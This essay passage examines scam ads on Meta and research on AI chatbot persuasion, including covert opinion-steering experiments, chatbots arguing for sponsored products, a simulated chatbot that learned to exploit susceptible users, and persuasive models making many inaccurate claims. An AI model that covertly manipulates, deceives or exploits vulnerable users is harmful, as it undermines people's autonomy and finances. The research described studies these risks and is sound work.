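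There is a good case for these rules even if the ads' effects are small. A label lets opponents and journalists check what a campaign tells different groups, and people may reasonably object to a party using their private data, whether or not its ads persuade them.

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop serving political ads in the EU, and Meta announced the same in July 2025, citing "unworkable requirements". Both had stopped by the time the rules took effect. Meta's ban also covers ads on social issues, so charities can no longer buy ads on its platforms about subjects such as migration.

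The withdrawal ended most paid political targeting on these platforms in the EU, but unpaid political posts still spread through the feeds. Parties that have a large following or are good at provoking people lose little compared with a new party that needs to pay for attention. A paid influencer's video also counts as political advertising under the EU's rules, but the rules can't reveal hidden payments like those in Romania.

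### Scam ads on Meta

On 6 November 2025, Reuters published an investigation by Jeff Horwitz into how much Meta earns from fraudulent ads, which is reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Internal documents showed that in late 2024 Meta expected about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, to come from ads for scams and banned goods. According to one document, users saw an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Meta had about 3.35 billion daily users at the time, so each would have seen four or five of these ads a day on average. According to another document, these ads earned Meta about $7 billion a year.

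The documents also describe the feedback assumed in the invented auction above. People who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system delivers ads according to a user's apparent interests. The same mechanism shows a gardener more ads for tools, but here it makes someone who has clicked on one scam ad more likely to click on another. Reuters did not report how many more scam ads these users see.

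Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. If the software's estimates are accurate, 90 out of 100 advertisers with a score of 90% are frauds, and the rule would ban none of them. A lower threshold would catch more frauds but would also ban more honest businesses. That risk hardly explains why some high-spending accounts could collect more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it.

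Suspected scammers below the threshold had to pay more to win an auction. Meta saw these "penalty bids" as a way to make fraud less profitable. Suppose Meta counts only half of the trading scheme's bid in the invented auction. The scheme's value for the second user falls to $4 × 1.5% − $0.02 = $0.04, and the bank wins. But if another user's predicted chance of signing up is 3%, the scheme still wins with $0.10. Such a penalty protects people who are only somewhat susceptible, but not the most susceptible. A scammer who earns thousands of dollars from each victim can also afford to double the bid.

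Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's work. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. Tests of the penalty bids had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. The drop in revenue counts against the suspicion that the penalties were only a way to earn more from fraud.

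Fewer reports don't necessarily mean fewer scams, because people may stop reporting if nothing happens. Meta's own staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scam messages. Other documents suggest that concerns about revenue limited enforcement. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take measures that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, though Stone said this was not a hard limit. A crackdown on banned ads from China cut their share of Meta's Chinese revenue from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. After Meta disbanded the team running the crackdown, the share rose to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary.

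The documents are stronger evidence of how many scam ads people see than of how much money people lose to them. Meta's safety staff estimated that the company's platforms had a part in a third of all successful scams in the United States, but that estimate also includes scams that used fake profiles, hacked accounts and private messages. In one case, the FBI seized $214 million from the promoters of a stock scam that used Facebook and Instagram ads to draw people into WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers told them what to buy.

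Horwitz also tested how easily such an ad could run. Through agencies that resold protected accounts, he bought ads promising a weekly return of 10%, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. The ads reached over 20,000 people and brought in more than three dozen inquiries on a planned budget of about $300, or roughly $8 per inquiry. Meta's software offered ten AI-generated variants and the option to spend the money on whichever worked best. One suggested text promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Horwitz declined the variants and told everyone who replied that he was a reporter.

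### Lawsuits and advertiser checks

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing the Reuters articles. Santa Clara County in California followed in May 2026, and on 22 October Rhode Island became the first US state to sue over scam ads (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). Meta calls Rhode Island's lawsuit "unfounded" and says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year.

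Rhode Island accuses Meta of knowingly using people's data to help advertisers reach those most likely to fall for a scam, including the elderly (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). This allegation goes further than the Reuters investigation's passage on repeat clickers, which describes a by-product of ordinary personalization. A court may still find Meta responsible if the company knew about the by-product and left it in place.

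Section 230 could protect Meta here too, because other people wrote the ads. Meta invoked it against a suit over fake investment ads that used real advisers' faces (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). In August, a federal judge in California called Meta's arguments "very compelling" in a case brought by two financial professionals impersonated by scammers (Law360, *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*). Another California judge dismissed a proposed class action, finding that federal securities law barred the claims (Law360, *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*).

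The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group that has its own case against Meta, argues that the law does not give the company such broad immunity (MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026)). Rhode Island says Meta helped create the ads, and that argument may be the best way around Section 230. The "proven system" text that Meta's software suggested to Horwitz is the kind of evidence that would support it. Meta continues to face new suits, including one filed in September by three users who say they lost money to crypto schemes (MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026)).

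On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam ads, which had appeared billions of times in the EU. It suggested that Meta verify advertisers' identities, make it easier to report scams in bulk and share warning signs with banks (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

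Taiwan required platforms to verify every advertiser's identity and threatened Meta with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta calculated that the fines would exceed its profits there, and complied. Taiwan's government says investment scam ads fell by 96%. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it. The two figures are hard to compare, because Taiwan counted one kind of scam over a longer period and had also introduced other measures.

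Meta's tests also showed that when it blocked scammers' ads in Taiwan, its system showed them more often elsewhere, because many scammers choose several countries at once. According to one internal document, both the revenue and the harm moved to the remaining countries. Meta estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. It decided to verify them only where the law required it. Stone said verification was "not a silver bullet", but that 70% of revenue now came from advertisers Meta considered verified.

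### Shifting many voters or finding a few victims

A scammer can profit from ads that persuade only a few people. A political campaign needs small changes in a great many people, and the opposing campaign is trying to reverse them. Allcott and colleagues put the price of political ads on Facebook at about $25 per thousand views, or $25,000 per million. Their best estimate is that a million views would gain a candidate about 350 net votes, though the true figure could be zero. A scam that bought a million views at the same price and took $10,000 from each of five people would bring in $50,000, twice the price of the ads.

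Fraud also gives the system better data to learn from than political persuasion does. An advertiser can tell Meta which viewers signed up or paid, and the software then looks for more people like them. Because ballots are secret, no campaign can report which viewers changed their vote. Campaigns can report donations, which may help explain why so many political ads ask for money. Like a scammer, a campaign seeking donors needs to find only a few receptive people.

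The scam in the example costs its audience an average of five cents per view, too little for any survey of people's finances to detect. Its victims make up a far smaller share of its audience than the 2% of users whom the simulated chatbot learned to exploit.

Bank records would be a better measure. Meta could block suspected scam ads for a million randomly chosen users, then compare how many of them lose money to fraud with the number in a similar group whose ads stay the same. If 1,000 people in each group lose money to other frauds, and another 100 in the group still shown the ads lose money because of them, the difference would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. Meta already has the scores it would need to choose which ads to block.

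## AI-written messages and chatbots tailored to one person

Meta's ad system looks for the people most likely to respond to an ad, but someone has to supply the ad. Like every recommender, it can only choose from what already exists. If nobody has posted an argument that would sway a nurse who worries about her pension, no recommender can show her one. A language model can write that argument on request, and a different one for her neighbour. In a chatbot, it can also answer their objections.

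Tailoring used to be crude because it was expensive to have people write many versions of a message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, an experiment on charity appeals, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) sorted Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Human writers had to produce 288 posts to give every group two posts for each of six charities. One more trait with two values would have doubled that number. A language model can write thousands of posts at almost no cost.

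Even when AI can write messages at little cost, tailoring them works only if the software knows something true about the reader that affects what would persuade her, and if she pays attention to the message.

### What ordinary writing reveals

A language model can guess some traits from whatever a person happens to write, without the personality quiz and records of page likes that Cambridge Analytica relied on. Lee, Kim and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), using texts by 3,511 Debate.org members who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats. They also used comments by 1,992 Reddit users, whose party they judged from well-received comments in a conservative or a Democratic forum. Two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, guessed the writer's party from one text at a time and rated their confidence from 1 to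 5.

The researchers scored the guesses with F1, a measure of accuracy on which random guessing between two equal groups gets about 0.5 and perfect guessing gets 1. From single texts, GPT-4o scored only 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit. It did much better when the researchers took the majority guess across each Reddit user's highest-confidence texts. It then scored 0.80 from forums on subjects other than politics, almost as high as its 0.83 from political forums.

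Combining weak guesses works because their errors partly cancel out. If each guess is right 62% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of nine guesses is right 77% of the time. One person's texts are not fully independent, so the gain is usually smaller, but selecting the confident guesses increases it. On Debate.org, the models could infer nearly as much from arguments about religion as from arguments about politics, and less from those about sport, music and fashion. The models also used cultural references that have become political, such as mentions of Taylor Swift and Tesla.

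The Reddit users were committed partisans whose own side liked their comments, so a model would probably do worse with people who have mixed views. Mistakes can matter, because in one of Caffier and colleagues' two experiments, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse.

Wearable devices could give chatbots signals that people never put into words. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people debate a chatbot while wearing a headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. People rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it secretly received these measurements, compared with 2.33 when it did not. However, the chatbot was told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone in the first condition but not the second, so the instructions may have mattered more than the data. With so few participants, the experiment justifies little beyond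 further research.

### The 81.2% figure

A widely cited experiment seems to show that tailoring makes messages much more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 people a side to argue on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents, human and AI, received their debate partner's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

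| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement with the opponent, compared with a human who had no personal data | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Suppose 40% of people came to agree with a human debate opponent who had no personal data about them. These estimates would then imply about 45% for GPT-4 without personal data and 55% for GPT-4 with it.

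The 81.2% figure therefore combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 personal data. Later papers have confused the two effects. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, cites the figure as the gain from personalization alone.

Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data isolates the effect of tailoring. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, but the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. The original paper called this difference statistically significant. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error, raised the P value from 0.04 to 0.07 and withdrew the claim that tailored GPT-4 had outperformed the plain version. The results are compatible with a large benefit from tailoring or none.

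### Tailored messages against good generic ones

Other experiments have compared tailored messages with generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write short messages on four political issues. Messages tailored to as many as nine facts about the reader moved opinions by 4.83 percentage points, generic messages by 6.20, and messages tailored to false facts about the reader by 3.12. The effect of the correctly tailored messages did not differ significantly from that of either other kind, and tailoring to more facts did not make messages more persuasive. This may be because GPT-4 wrote for a stereotype of each group, or because the best argument for a policy is much the same for everyone.

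*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found an advantage for political ads that matched the reader's personality. The results may differ partly because the researchers used different traits, since personality and demographic data are different guides to what appeals to someone. Hackenburg and Margetts accepted in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that their result doesn't prove that AI tailoring cannot work, and they expected later experiments to find some benefit.

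A much larger study did find a benefit, but it was small. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK talk for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The table shows how much various changes added to the shift in opinion.

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
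| --- | --- |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.43 |
| Training with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking the reply that software predicts will persuade most (openly available models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

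Personal information accounted for about a twentieth of the average shift of 9.4 points, and it never added more than one point in any version of the test.

To pick each reply, one model drafted at least 12 candidates, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, predicted which would change the person's mind the most. A recommender ranks posts by predicted engagement in much the same way, but here the items were newly written and ranked by their predicted effect on the user's opinion. The method raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024, so a campaign would not need the most advanced model.

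More persuasive settings tended to produce more false claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive settings moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points and produced about 22 factual claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. Telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. Giving reasons normally counts as persuasion rather than manipulation, but few people could check 22 claims during a short chat.

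### AI-written ads and campaign videos

Research on advertising also suggests that AI's advantage lies more in good general writing than in tailoring. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed 400 people ads designed for their personality, some written by AI and some by human experts. The participants preferred the AI ads 51.1% of the time, no better than chance. Another 800 people saw ads that used general methods, such as citing an authority or saying a product was popular, and preferred the AI versions 59.1% of the time. But these were stated preferences, which may not predict what people buy.

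Caffier and colleagues measured donations, though only small ones. Each participant could keep a ten-cent bonus or give some of it to charity. AI-written posts raised slightly more than human-written ones in both experiments, while tailoring helped in only one. The human writers were behavioural science students and members of the public, so the result doesn't show that AI would raise more than a professional fundraiser.

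*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven of the most capable models of 2025 with political campaign ads, in tests on 19,145 people. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds increased support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, while a conversation with a chatbot increased it by 20.3 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect, at 22.4 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 18.8.

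The chatbots' lead may come partly from having more time to make their case, since they wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation. Persuasion also depends heavily on the issue. In the experiments by Coppock and colleagues, ads about presidential candidates changed voting intentions by less than one point, so a chatbot that easily shifts views on tuition fees may do little to change how people vote.

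Chen, Kalla and Le also found that instructing GPT-4.1 to use facts lowered its effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, so the large gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found may not carry over to all models.

### Advice over five days

People use some chatbots every day, and one that remembers them might gain influence over them gradually. Most experiments can't detect this. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most of the studies it reviewed test a single, simplified encounter, and it found only one that explicitly used personalization.

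In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot with memory of earlier conversations, one given their answers to a long survey, or one given no information about them. As the days passed, people felt closer to the chatbot and rated it more useful, but personalization made no measurable difference to either. In a test of over-reliance, personalization also did not make people accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions.

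On the first day, people were less willing to follow advice from the personalized chatbots. The one with a memory had no information about the user yet, so its instructions to personalize probably put people off. By the end of the study, this gap had narrowed.

The number of personal details people revealed rose faster with the chatbot that had a memory, although they did not report sharing more. The difference was small and came from an exploratory analysis. If it holds up, a chatbot's memory may matter more for how much its owner learns about users than for how persuasive the chatbot is.

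### Eight weeks of covert arguments

In most experiments on political persuasion, researchers pay people to discuss a political issue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search and voice features, powered by DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota.

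After 3,160 people had used a chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups kept the unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

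| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One overt conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in support for the chatbot's side on a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical amount of text about basic income per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

Brackets give 95% confidence intervals. If opinions follow a bell curve, the overt conversation would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile, and the covert arguments would move the same person to about the 51st.

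The chatbot found an opening to raise basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject. Even so, the group rated the chatbot 0.13 SD higher for "trying to persuade" them and said they were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. Their actual use didn't measurably fall during the study, perhaps because the researchers were paying them to have ten conversations a week.

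### Rarity explains only part of the gap

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because persuasive conversations rarely occur in ordinary use. But their figures suggest that rarity is the smaller part of the explanation. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of encountering the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If everyone who encountered it had moved by 0.36 SD, the group's average would have shifted by about 0.18 SD, five times the actual result. The estimated effect on people who encountered it was only 0.068 SD.

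The researchers also used earlier conversations to predict how many opportunities for persuasion each person would offer. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not shift more.

The covert arguments were probably weaker because they were short and came up in conversations about something else. Their effect may also have faded, since the final survey came immediately after the overt conversation but possibly weeks after a covert argument. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. At that rate, the overt conversation's effect would shrink from 0.36 SD to about 0.14, which is still twice the effect on people who encountered the covert argument. Fading could therefore explain much of the difference, and brevity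 could explain some of the rest.

Another test supports the idea that attention matters. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it favourably to some of them. Those people's opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The chatbot could evidently persuade the same users when they were thinking about the subject.

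Results from a single issue are hard to generalize. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, which should make their opinions easier to change than opinions on abortion or a presidential race. Paying people to use the chatbot also gave it more chances to influence them than it would normally have. On the other hand, the researchers told the chatbot to be discreet and did not train it to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. A company willing to risk discovery could push its views harder. It could also slant answers on many subjects at once, which this experiment didn't test.

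### Whether a feed could supply the exposure

A feed can show users economic topics before they bring up the economy, and Velez and colleagues used this themselves. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered basic income, so they added an economics story to the app's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. Three weeks later, the share had reached 60%. At the earlier pace, that would have taken 11 more weeks.

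In a hypothetical example, a person sees 200 posts a day, and one of them contains an argument written for her. She gets seven such posts a week, while people in the covert group got roughly one persuasive conversation every three weeks. But she may scroll past all seven, and she can't discuss her objections with a post as she could in a conversation. A feed could show her tailored arguments often and still have trouble getting her attention, though it can learn from watch time which posts make her stop.

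Ordinary posts can have an effect under these conditions. Seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed shifted opinions on policy and current news by 0.12 SD among people who had previously avoided it, more than three times the effect of the covert chatbot. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions. X's feed also led people to follow activists, and a stream of messages from an unknown source might not win the same loyalty.

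In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI launched Sora, an app with a similar feed. People create these videos by describing what they want, and the software then decides who sees them. This gives the software more videos to choose from, but it still selects from existing ones. A more personalized feed would generate each post for the person about to see it.

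Some of the data for such a feed already exists. In June 2026, Meta announced that it would use people's activity on other companies' apps and websites to personalize their home feeds and its chatbot's replies (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*). Users can turn off the personalization, but Meta will still collect the data.

No published experiment appears to have tested software that infers a trait from a person's real behaviour, writes messages to suit that trait and places them in the person's feed for months. Existing studies test these steps separately. Most also compare tailored messages with generic ones in surveys that make people read to the end, so they would miss any advantage tailoring might have in getting someone to read a message in a feed.

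### Chatbot conversations as advertising data

Advertising has combined conversation with targeting faster than politics has. Meta has used people's conversations with its chatbot to target ads since 16 December 2025, according to Proton's *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025). A Japanese government working group examined four large platforms in 2026 and found that Meta does this with users aged 18 and over, according to 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026).

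When Meta announced the practice, it said that it would not use conversations about politics, religion or health to choose ads. But Lee and colleagues' models could often identify a person's political party from conversations about other things, so excluding a topic doesn't prevent a system from inferring the related trait. This doesn't show that Meta makes such inferences.

OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported in October 2026 that the ads were available in 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of the conversation, runs an auction and places the winning ad.

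Reports differ on how much personal data ChatGPT uses to choose ads. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes ads based on the current conversation and not on past chats or memories. *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização* (Teixeira, 2026) reports that in Brazil the system also uses a person's chat history. The rules may vary by country or by the user's settings. OpenAI says it doesn't share personal data with advertisers, but an ad can exploit a person's weakness even if the advertiser never learns who saw it.

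### When the user asks for advice

A chatbot can promote a book as soon as someone asks which one to buy, whereas it has to wait for a chance to mention basic income. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

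| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that argued for sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that argued for them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

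Giving sponsored books better placement had little effect on its own, but the share of people who chose one nearly tripled when the chatbot argued for them. The labels did not significantly reduce that share. Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, as expected from Velez and colleagues' experiment, but people still chose sponsored books about twice as often as they would have by chance.

Being steered did not clearly harm the participants. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the rest to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. When they learned about the promotion, the share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points, so some people did mind. The harm would be greater if companies paid to promote worse or more expensive products. In an earlier test described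 in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when their instructions gently favoured the sponsored one.

Users can partly defend themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that the most effective short user request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten openly available models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. However, users have little reason to make such a request unless they suspect a bias, and few of the book buyers noticed one.

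When OpenAI introduced ads, it said they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. If it keeps to this, ordinary ChatGPT ads are more like the books listed first than the ones the chatbot argued for. The distinction is less clear for Sponsored Agents, which let people start a conversation with a company's chatbot after clicking on its ad. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* described a test of this newer format.

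This format might not be limited by rarity, as covert persuasion was. The auction selects someone likely to be interested, and once that person clicks, the chatbot can try to persuade them at length. The user knows that a company is paying for the conversation, but labels made little difference in the book experiment. There appears to be no published evidence on how these chatbots affect what people buy, or whether they work especially well on people who are lonely, in debt or easily pressured.

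### Finding messages that only one person sees

Velez and colleagues point out that a covert campaign run through a chatbot has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Outsiders could ask it the same questions every week and check whether its answers change. This would work well against a company that gave every user the same slanted answer.

Auditing would work less well against tailored replies. The simulated chatbot that singled out a susceptible 2% of users had only one or two turns of conversation to use, while a chatbot with a memory has far more. Journalists can compare the versions of an ad that a campaign shows to different groups, but there may be no other version of a reply written for one person. Auditors would need test accounts with long and varied histories, or conversations donated by real users, because a new account shows only how the chatbot responds to someone with no history.
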